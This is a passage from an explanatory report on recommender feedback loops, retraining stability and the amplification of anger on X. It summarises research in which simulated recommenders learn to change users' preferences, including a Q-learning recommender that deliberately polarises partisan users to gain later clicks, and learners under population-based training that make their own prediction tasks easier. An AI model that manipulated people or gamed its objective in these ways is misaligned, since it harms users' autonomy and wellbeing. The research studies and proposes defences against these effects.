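Better scoring rules offer a partial remedy. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model with yes-or-no outcomes and audits. Oesterheld and colleagues show that other rules can bring the best forecast as close to the truth as desired when there are two outcomes and the forecaster's influence is bounded, but these rules make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others, which would be impractical. With three or more outcomes, as when a model predicts which of Facebook's six reactions a user will choose, no proper scoring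 rule can guarantee this closeness.

### Where retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is smooth, so that small changes in the data or the parameters change its gradient only slightly. The number β limits how fast the gradient can change.
- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward by at least a certain amount, γ, in every direction. Each round then has one clearly best model.
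- The data are not too sensitive to the model. Changing the parameters by some distance moves the data by at most ε times that distance, and ε is less than γ/β.

Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the anger example, ε is 0.5 and both β and γ are 2, so the distance halves each round, as in the sequence 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75.

Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose a service shows soothing posts to anyone whose predicted chance of anger is at least 50% and infuriating posts to everyone else, and both kinds of post always work. If the model predicts anger for everyone, everyone stays calm, so the next model predicts calm and everyone gets angry. Perdomo and colleagues use the same pattern of outcomes to show that a stable model may not exist.

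Even when stable models exist, there may be several. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, which affects whether readers help to cause or prevent the run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the probability of a run after readers react. Under their formula, repeated retraining moves the forecast to 10% from any start below 60% and to 90% from any start above it. If reactions to a feed followed the same formula, a service that trained its first model during an angry month could end up with a much angrier audience than one that started in a quiet month.

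Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show that stability is possible in many more cases if a service can randomise between models. They study "no-regret" algorithms, which update repeatedly and whose average loss approaches or beats that of the best fixed model on the same data. Choosing at random among the models such an algorithm has produced is approximately stable, however people respond, and the approximation improves over time. In the soothing-posts example, retraining on the whole history instead of only the last round brings the predictions close to 50%.

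Farina and Perdomo conclude that common training methods naturally prevent runaway feedback loops. But the no-regret comparison uses only the data that the deployed models produced, not the data that a different model would have produced, so it guarantees stability but not optimality. Stability also doesn't imply that people are well off. In the anger example with a = 0.4, 80% of users are angry in the stable state.

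Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies outcomes of the same form as the anger example:

average outcome = stable signal + β × prediction

The stable signal is the part that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and β now stands for the model's influence. Without correction, retraining settles only if β is between −1 and 1. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on large predictions makes it settle however strong the influence is. For a platform where clicks depend 90% on ranking and 10% on quality, Hardt argues that repeated training would eventually order items by quality.

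This result concerns the order of the posts, not the size of the reactions. Without a penalty, retraining settles at the stable signal divided by 1 − β, which is twice the signal when β is 0.5 and ten times the signal when β is 0.9. If β is the same for every post, the reactions to all of them grow but their order stays the same.

The order can change if the model influences some posts more than others, which Hardt's formulas also cover. Suppose a calm post has a stable signal of 0.3 and a β of 0.4, while a provocative post has a signal of 0.2 and a β of 0.7. Retraining settles at 0.5 for the calm post and 0.67 for the provocative one, so the provocative post ranks higher even though the calm one had more appeal of its own.

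Hardt also shows how a service could measure its influence from three successive models. In the anger example, the predictions 0, 0.4 and 0.6 rise by 0.4 and then by 0.2. Dividing the second rise by the first gives β = 0.5, from which the service can work out that a = 0.4. The method assumes that nothing else changes people's reactions between rounds, which would be hard to ensure on a feed that follows the news.

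### Do such systems make people more predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is known for a strong version of this claim. The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes a passage from his book *Human Compatible*. Russell argues there that the solution for an algorithm designed to maximise clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show users what they like. The algorithm can then supply items that they are likely to click. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. The post calls his claim "pretty bold and surprising".

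Performative prediction supports part of Russell's argument, since a model's loss can fall when people become more predictable. But a service that maximises clicks gains nothing from a user who predictably ignores everything. In the anger example with a = 0.2, maximising reactions makes 70% of users angry, and users' reactions are then harder to predict than when 20% are angry. Russell's argument is more convincing for a service that chooses among many items, because knowing which one a user will click helps it to choose. The anger example omits this advantage because it has only one possible reaction.

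The argument also depends on how the system learns. In the BBC Reith Lectures, Russell said that an algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to maximise its own reward, "like any rational entity", according to Computing's *Social media*. This describes a system whose training counts the effects of changing people towards its reward. A click predictor retrained every night on the previous day's data may still change its users, as the doubling of anger shows, but its training does not favour the changes that would make them most predictable.

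Data from a running service may not settle the matter. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that it is hard to know whether a recommender has learned about its users, the users have changed on their own, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. Perdomo notes that a predictor can make outcomes match its forecasts, and then appear to predict them very well without influencing them. Telling these explanations apart requires varying the predictions and observing how people respond, which is easiest with simulated users.

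## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

Krueger and colleagues built three simulations to find out which training methods lead a system to change its own data. Two are "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive its training reveals. The third is a news recommender whose simulated readers change in response to the articles they see.

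### A wrong prediction that pays off later

In the first unit test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B, with no information to go on. Both have an average of zero, and B has a variance of 1. A is exactly zero if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for B on the previous step. Otherwise, A has a variance of σ².

The most accurate prediction for each number is zero. A learner that predicts c for B has an expected squared error of 1 + c², so predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current error. In return, the error on A falls by σ² on the next step. The trade is worthwhile if σ² is more than 0.25. If σ² is 1, for example, a learner that always makes the wrong prediction has a much lower total error:

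| Prediction for B | Error on B | Error on A | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Just over 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

Ordinary training does not lead learners to make this trade. Gradient descent adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error. The slope of the expected error on B is 2c, so training pushes c toward zero from any starting point. The slope does not include the saving on A, because it comes one step later. The incentive is therefore present but hidden, and learners trained this way passed the test.

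Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and ranks them at regular intervals. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. They ranked learners by their error on the last step of the interval. A learner whose prediction for B happened to be above 0.5 one step earlier would tend to have a low error on the last step, so the outer loop would be more likely to copy it.

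With large populations, learners often failed the test by predicting more than 0.5 for B. Larger populations are more likely to contain a learner that happens to make the trade, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy that learner. The standard for a good score had not changed, and both loops still favoured low error, but the outer loop could favour learners that had made their own task easier.

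### Playing against one's past self

The second unit test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's immediate reward by 0.5, whatever it did before, but raises its reward in the next round by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. An agent that cares only about its immediate reward should still defect. Krueger and colleagues count defection as a pass because they are testing whether supposedly myopic training ignores later rewards.

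Agents passed when they trained only on immediate reward, but large populations often learned to cooperate once the researchers added population-based training. The researchers also tried a reinforcement learning algorithm as the outer loop, which maximised total reward over an interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round, which suggests that an outer loop can reveal the incentive just by crediting behaviour with later rewards.

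Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it ranked agents after every round. This happened because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last round too, so it tends to have a higher reward. If one agent defects in a population of cooperators, it earns 0.5 in the first round and the outer loop copies it. If it defects again, it earns −0.5, less than the cooperators' 0, and the outer loop may overwrite it.

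The same correlation can mislead an agent that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the higher estimate, and set it to ignore all future rewards. If the agent's previous move were cooperation as often as defection, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent usually repeats its last move, so it mostly receives −0.5 for defecting twice in a row or 0 for cooperating twice in a row, which can make its estimate for cooperating higher.

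In 10 of 30 runs, the agents cooperated most of the time. Their estimates for the two actions stayed close together, at about −0.07, and the cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. To get this result, the researchers had to give each agent an artificial memory of a badly rewarded defection and start it in the state that follows cooperation. Without this preparation, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment shows that ignoring future rewards doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it doesn't show that such failures are common.

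### A simulated news service

The news recommender simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user has a level of loyalty, which affects how often they visit, and a level of interest in each type of article. At each step, a user visits. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which type of article the user will click and puts an article in the top position. The user then clicks an article, usually one that interests them.

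The top article changes the user's type in two ways:

new loyalty = old loyalty + 0.03 × interest in the top article

new interest in that type of article = old interest + 0.003

The simulation then rescales the user's interests, so that more interest in one type of article means less in the others. A recommender that keeps showing sport to the same users therefore makes them more interested in sport. It can also become more accurate without changing anyone's interests, if the users it predicts well become a larger share of its audience.

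Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the same starting population of users. Every 10 steps, the outer loop replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate. They ran 20 trials with this selection and 20 without it, using matched random seeds. With selection, accuracy improved faster, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. One type of user typically came to dominate the audience after a few hundred steps.

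Selection might increase drift simply by producing more accurate recommenders, which show people their favourite topics more consistently and so strengthen those interests under the simulation's rules. The researchers therefore compared recommenders with similar accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, those from the selected populations caused less change than the others. They caused more change only above 60%, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can take advantage of the incentive.

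This comparison supports the idea that selection revealed an incentive to change users, but it is not conclusive. Drift accumulates over time, and the selected populations became accurate sooner, so they may have spent longer changing users at high accuracy. The 60% threshold is specific to this simulation and cannot be used to predict where a threshold might lie for a real feed. The main results held only when user types were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests.

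Krueger and colleagues found that an outer loop increased the drift. They stress that they built the drift itself into the simulation, so its existence is not a finding.

### Moving learners between environments

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues proposed "context swapping". Each learner works in its own copy of the environment and moves to a different copy at every step. With swapping, a learner in the first unit test that accepts an extra error of 0.25 leaves the benefit to the next learner in that copy, a rival in the ranking. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, no learner returns to the same copy before the outer loop ranks them.

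In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without an outer loop. It also stopped Q-learning agents from settling into cooperation. The main exception was a population of only 10 agents ranked after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news simulation, swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed under population-based training. Without that training, it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues suggest that swapping doesn't suit this environment because the copies diverge. One population may become keen on sport while another turns to politics, so a recommender moved between them keeps making wrong predictions.

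In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) repeated the news experiment with 100 random seeds. They found that swapping slowed the drift in users' interests at first, because it slowed learning, but eventually led to more drift. Exposure to varied populations made the recommenders more accurate, which led them to show users the same topics more often.

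The same researchers also tried to remove the incentive. The outer loop scored recommenders as if their recommendations had not affected users' interests, for instance by holding those interests at their starting values. A recommender could then not improve its rank by changing them. This reduced drift but did not stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw. The amount of drift is therefore a poor measure of a recommender's incentive to cause it.

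### Polarise first, satisfy later

When a recommender plans ahead, its training credits a recommendation with later clicks, which reveals the incentive to change users even without an outer loop. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions as part of a strategy to maximise long-term engagement. A recommender *exploits* user tampering, in the paper's terms, if it would have learned to make different recommendations in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences, so one that changes its users only as a side effect does not meet the definition.

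Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It earns 1 for every click. Its only information about the user is how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many of them the user clicked. The training population has five users:

| User | Clicks on left-wing articles | Clicks on centrist articles | Clicks on right-wing articles |
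|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

These are the users' starting probabilities. Whenever the recommender shows a left-wing user a right-wing article, the user becomes more likely to click left-wing articles, up to a probability of 75%. Right-wing users react the same way to left-wing articles, while the centrist does not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, but they greatly simplified the findings.

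To see why planning matters, suppose that each opposing article multiplies the user's chance of clicking a friendly one by 1.1, a figure chosen only for illustration. Thirty left-wing articles would get an average of 12 clicks from the strong left user. If the recommender showed seven right-wing articles first, those would get only 0.7 clicks, but the user's chance of clicking a left-wing article would reach the 75% limit. The remaining 23 recommendations would then get 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18. A myopic recommender that knew the user's preferences would never show the first right-wing article, because that recommendation would get 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing one.

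Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, so a click one step later counted for 99.9% as much as an immediate click. With left-wing users, it learned a three-phase strategy. It first showed them centrist and left-wing articles to test their preferences. In the second quarter of the session it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these got few clicks. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategies on users who were not part of its training.

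The recommender couldn't change the centrist user's preferences, and it mostly served that user centrist articles from the start. This is good evidence that training taught the recommender to polarise people because polarisation increased its reward. General experimentation would not explain why it sent only partisan users articles they disliked.

The gain in clicks was small, however. A crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the source that had the best record, earned similar rewards. Some of its random choices would also have polarised users by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans find the small gain more worrying, because training repeatedly produced a manipulative strategy although a safer one was almost as good. A company might also be able to avoid such a strategy while losing few clicks. But the simulation had only three sources,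 short sessions and an influence on users that the researchers had programmed in, so it cannot show how often a commercial recommender would learn a similar strategy.

### Penalising shifts in preference

Carroll and colleagues also simulated a recommender that plans ahead, then tried to stop it from changing users too much. In the simulation, a user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and neighbouring directions stand for similar tastes. The user sees a selection of items and is more likely to choose one that matches their current preferences. Engagement is highest when the chosen item points in the same direction as those preferences.

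Each simulated user forms an expectation of what the recommender will offer, then moves toward preferences that those items would satisfy, because such preferences are more convenient to hold. The user also gives some weight to current preferences. The idea comes from an economic theory of chosen preferences. A recommender can change these users' preferences by showing them many items of one kind until they come to expect that kind.

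The simulation also included an incentive to change users. In two regions of the circle, users chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. All the users started between these regions. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove them into one small region. A myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

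To decide how much change is too much, Carroll and colleagues compare users' actual preferences with "safe" ones that the designers trust not to be especially harmful. They use two versions: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that chose items at random. They call the second version natural preference shifts. The distance from safe preferences is:

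distance = engagement under actual preferences − engagement with the same items under safe preferences

If E is engagement under actual preferences, and E_safe is engagement with the same items under safe preferences, subtracting a penalty of λ times this distance gives:

E − λ(E − E_safe) = (1 − λ)E + λE_safe

The penalty therefore rewards the recommender for choosing items that the user would also have liked without its influence. If λ is one third for each of the two kinds of safe preference, all three measures of engagement have equal weight, as they did in the experiments. An item that scores 0.9 under the preferences the recommender has created but 0 under both safe preferences then has a combined score of 0.3. It would lose to an item that scores 0.5 on all three.

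The results below come from an idealised test in which the researchers knew exactly how users would respond. Each figure is a total averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

| Engagement with the chosen items under | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
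| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but it chose items that users would not have liked under either their initial or their natural preferences. With the penalty, it chose items they would have liked under both, but its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop of about 30% slight, though a company might disagree. The higher scores for initial and natural preferences are less surprising, because training rewarded them directly.

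A real service can't observe preferences or safely try out a manipulative recommender, so the researchers repeated the test with a learned model of users. They trained a neural network on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen under earlier recommenders, then used it to predict how preferences would change under a new one. Recommenders trained against this model with the penalty still did well on the true simulated users. But the model overestimated the combined score of the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, putting it at 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. That recommender still ranked below the penalised one, but a check that underestimates harm could lead a service to approve a system it should reject.

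The choice of safe preferences is harder to defend than the algebra. A random feed isn't the same as having no recommender, and people may change for good reasons, such as discovering music they love. The penalty would count some of these changes against the system. A later proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), instead caps both the total shift in a person's preferences and the size of each step, relative to a baseline policy. It also notes that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development. A cap allows small changes that a penalty would discourage, but someone still has to choose the baseline and measure the shift.

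### Evidence from real users

Some companies already train recommenders for long-term results. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes recommenders that predict how strong a person's listening habit with an item will become, rather than only whether the person will briefly try it. In repeated A/B tests, this approach increased engagement with the app. It favors recommendations that form habits, which may be what listeners want, but the tests did not measure whether it made their tastes easier to predict.

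The clearest recent demonstration of the feedback loop comes from a campaign meant to reduce use of a Chinese short-video platform. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied the campaign, for which the platform recruited 28 celebrities to tell viewers to go to bed. For one week in 2022, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 in a control group.

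Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign, even though the platform had boosted at most one video per user. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The recommender learned from these users' new responses to the reminders and then showed them more videos about celebrities.

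The random assignment is strong evidence that the campaign caused the increase. The proposed mechanism is less certain, although changes in the kinds of video that users later received support it. The study differs from the simulations because, according to the researchers, the recommender detected an interest that users already had, and nothing suggests that it had learned in training to create one.

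Experiments on people's opinions give mixed results. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction and made them more likely to follow conservative accounts. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, perhaps because they kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation, which is how much people like their own party and dislike the other.

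Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an imitation of YouTube, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Making the recommendations more partisan had no detectable polarising effect in the short term. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments cannot rule out changes that build up over months. But they are evidence against assuming that opinions shift as easily as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where a few opposing articles were enough to shift them.

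None of these experiments compared a recommender that had an incentive to change its users with one that didn't. Such a test would require a company to deploy a system that might manipulate people and wait long enough to see whether it did. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) calls closed-loop simulation the primary method for studying long-term feedback when online experiments are infeasible. Its simulated users are language models with personas and memories, which may behave more like real people than users modeled with a few equations.

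### From interests to arousal

The simulations model interests, loyalty, political leanings and tastes, but not emotion. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, for example, a right-wing article that might well infuriate a left-wing reader only changes that reader's chance of clicking other articles. Applying these results to arousal requires several further assumptions.

In the news simulation, a user who becomes more interested in sport stays that way until later recommendations change their interests, but anger at a post may fade before the user next opens the app. A system that plans ahead would therefore gain from provoking a user today only if this made them quicker to react next week or changed what they would see then. For example, they might follow an account that regularly posts things that annoy them. New follows persisted in the experiment on X, which makes this second route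 plausible, although that study did not measure anger.

Aroused people would also have to be worth more to the system. The evidence on sharing suggests that they may react more often, but they are not always more predictable, as in the earlier anger example.

People would also have to keep using the service. If provocation drives readers away, a system that maximises total clicks loses the clicks they would have made, but one that maximises accuracy might benefit from their departure. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an outlet whose inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and alienates moderates. The recommender's measured performance can improve as a result. The audience would become angrier on average even if no individual reader did.

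Finally, unless provocation is rewarded immediately, a system will learn to provoke only if its training counts later rewards. The simulated recommender had to give up clicks to polarise people, because partisan users rarely clicked the opposing articles it showed them. On a feed that rewards replies, the same article might get an angry reply straight away.

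## X's feed and the angry reply

X ranks posts in its main feed, For You, by predicting what each user will do with each post. In a post's score, a likely reply carries more weight than a likely like, whether the reply is a compliment or an insult. A post that makes people angry enough to answer can therefore rank highly. X has published much of the code, so outsiders can examine the formula, but the weights have changed and many descriptions of the formula mix up the versions.

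### How X scores a post

For each post and user, a model predicts the chance of several actions, such as liking the post, replying to it, or muting its author. X multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + …

Unwelcome actions, such as reporting a post, have negative weights. X then makes adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the feed, and puts high-scoring posts near the top.

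The pressure toward provocation comes from the weights, which people at X choose, not from the model's training to predict accurately. In the current version, the model also takes a user's recent actions as input, so an angry reply can affect the next feed before any retraining.

The weights apply to the predicted chances that one viewer will take each action, not to counts of what other people have done. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the code X released in August 2026, uses this to correct a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes. The claim comes from dividing the weight of a report (−234) by the weight of a like (0.5), but the formula doesn't subtract anything for each report a post has received. Weights also account for how common an action is, because a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score. So a reply weight ten times the like weight doesn't mean X values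 a reply ten times as much.

### Which release each weight comes from

When Twitter first released its ranking code in 2023, the main files contained only placeholders for the weights. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* reports that the values were in a separate collection of machine-learning code: 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics quotes an early reading by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, that values a reply at 27 retweets and a like at half a retweet. That would make the reply weight 27 instead of 13.5. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Twitter updated the file once after the release. This may explain the difference.

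The code released in January 2026 uses a new model based on Grok, the language model built by X's sister company xAI. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that X had removed almost all hand-coded features, leaving the model to learn from patterns of engagement. X explained in the release notes that the final score was still a weighted combination of predicted actions, but it did not publish the weights. A copy of the scoring code on Mintlify names the weights but gives no values. Rumours of a "75x" boost for replies circulated anyway, and VentureBeat (2026) reports that developers who examined the code found the real numbers hidden. The 75 matches the 2023 weight for a reply that the original post's author engages with.

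Roberg (2026) tried to analyse an update from May 2026 and found that it still lacked the weights file (*xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*). X included the weights in August, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

| Release | Weight of a like | Weight of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5, with a separate weight of 75 if the author engages with the reply |
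| January 2026 | not published | not published |
| May 2026 | not published | not published |
| August 2026 | 0.5 | 5, or 20 on original posts by people who follow the user and whom the user follows back |

The public record therefore has a gap of about three years, which matters for research on feeds from that period. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs exactly the code it publishes. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* adds that preferences once visible in the source code may now be built into the trained model, where reading the code would not reveal them.

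### How a better-liked post can lose

Suppose, for illustration, that X is choosing between two posts for the same user. One is a photograph of a friend's garden, which the user has a 10% chance of liking and a 0.5% chance of answering. The other is a stranger's insult to the user's home town, with a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. Leaving out all other actions and adjustments, the 2023 weights give:

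- garden: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.118
- insult: 0.5 × 0.03 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.285

The insult scores more than twice as high, although the user is over three times as likely to like the garden. With the ordinary weights from August 2026, the gap is smaller, with the insult at 0.115 and the garden at 0.075.

Negative weights can reverse the result. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists the August weight for marking a post "not interested" as −43.2. If the user were 0.1 percentage points more likely to do this to the insult than to the garden, the insult's score would fall by 0.043 relative to the garden's, and the garden would rank first. The formula thus favours posts that irritate people into replying but not into marking them "not interested". The code alone does not show how often X's model distinguishes between the two.

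### What Twitter's ranking amplified

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares what 806 American users saw in February 2023, shortly before Twitter released its code, with what they would have seen without the ranking. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each participant's personalised feed while hiding the page. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed.

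Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, which usually mixed the two feeds together. For each tweet, they judged which emotions the author was expressing, reported how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered the tweet political, they also rated its ideological leaning, whether it expressed hostility toward the side they opposed, and how it changed their feelings about each side.

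This design separates the effects of ranking from people's choices about whom to follow, which research on sharing often cannot do. The differences below are in standard deviations of the ratings in the chronological feed. By a common convention in psychology, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Personalised feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
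| Anxiety expressed by authors | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by authors | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |

Among political tweets alone, the increase in expressed anger was 0.75. Ratings by GPT-4, a language model, were qualitatively similar, which makes it less likely that the results only reflect how partisan readers interpret tweets.

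Arousal alone does not explain this pattern. Anxiety is high in arousal and sadness is low, yet the ranking amplified them about equally. It amplified anger twice as much as either. This fits the idea that anger makes people approach whatever provoked them, which on Twitter could mean replying. But the ranking used about ten predicted actions and the audit compared whole feeds, so the audit cannot show that the reply prediction caused the difference.

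Readers also felt more of every emotion when reading tweets from the personalised feed. Anger rose by 0.27, anxiety and happiness by 0.12 each, and sadness by 0.09. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they assumed that pleasant feelings would best keep people coming back. Platforms use A/B tests to find ranking algorithms that do this. If angry readers return at least as often as contented ones, this outer loop of testing would give a company no reason to remove the anger.

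Readers wanted tweets from the personalised feed slightly more overall (0.06 standard deviations), but wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the personalised feed, and Gauthier and colleagues found that switching people to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement.

The audit is good evidence that the ranking system promoted angry tweets beyond what users would have seen just from the accounts they chose to follow. It is weaker evidence about lasting effects on readers, who judged each tweet immediately after reading it. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a large national survey, and rating twenty tweets in a row differs from scrolling past them. The ranking may also have influenced the chronological feed, by showing people accounts that they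 later followed and by rewarding authors for writing angrier tweets. In that case, the comparison would understate the ranking's effect.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked tweets by stated preference. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent, and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random.

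The feed based on users' stated preferences contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than Twitter's personalised feed, both in the tweets and in readers' reactions to them. It was also less partisan and less hostile. A system can therefore follow people's preferences without showing them more anger, but much depends on whether it asks users for those preferences or infers them from engagement.

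The feed based on what readers said they wanted was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from their political opponents. It was less hostile because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those produced by the engagement-based feed. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a more pleasant feed that also agrees with them more.

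This trade-off may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties by placing less hostile tweets higher instead of ordering them at random, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more tweets from their own side. They also had very few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had selected about half of them. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts by political opponents.

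All of these results are exploratory, and nobody used the simulated feed day after day. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, a 2023 experiment, gives some idea of how people might respond. It compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with those based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But the second kind left them feeling that their time was better spent, and more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

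A service can ask people about their values instead of about individual posts. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, had a language model label X posts according to 19 basic human values, such as achievement and caring, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They then reordered users' feeds to favour the values each user considered important. In one experiment, 141 people gave their priorities in a questionnaire. In another, 250 people set them with controls and watched the feed change.

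Participants could tell the reordered feed from X's original in a blind comparison, though this became harder as they combined more values. Across 188 reordered feeds, the order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.06. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Recognising one's values in a feed is a modest test, since it doesn't establish that the feed makes people less angry or that they would keep using it.

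Many companies already use some stated preferences. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that many platforms predict users' answers to surveys about individual posts, and that ranking by these predictions can improve retention. X's August code has a place for a survey in the feed, and its large penalty for "not interested" also responds to a stated preference. But people answer surveys and press such buttons far less often than they click or scroll, so models have less data to learn from. A company that earns money from advertising may also hesitate to give these answers much weight if people then spend less time on the service.

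### Evidence that replies drive the mismatch

A later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at replies. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They measured each participant's values on Schwartz's scale and used a browser extension to collect posts from the For You feed and from accounts the participant followed. A language model labelled the values expressed in the posts. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the For You feed.

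They compared these results with participants' own values using rank correlations, which run from 1 for the same order of priorities to −1 for the reverse. The posts available from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.302 with participants' values, so people generally followed accounts that shared their priorities. But the values that X's ranking amplified had a correlation of −0.150. The correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans.

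In a preregistered replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037), so the mismatch for Democrats is the more reliable finding. The ranking had little relation to Republicans' stated values in either study.

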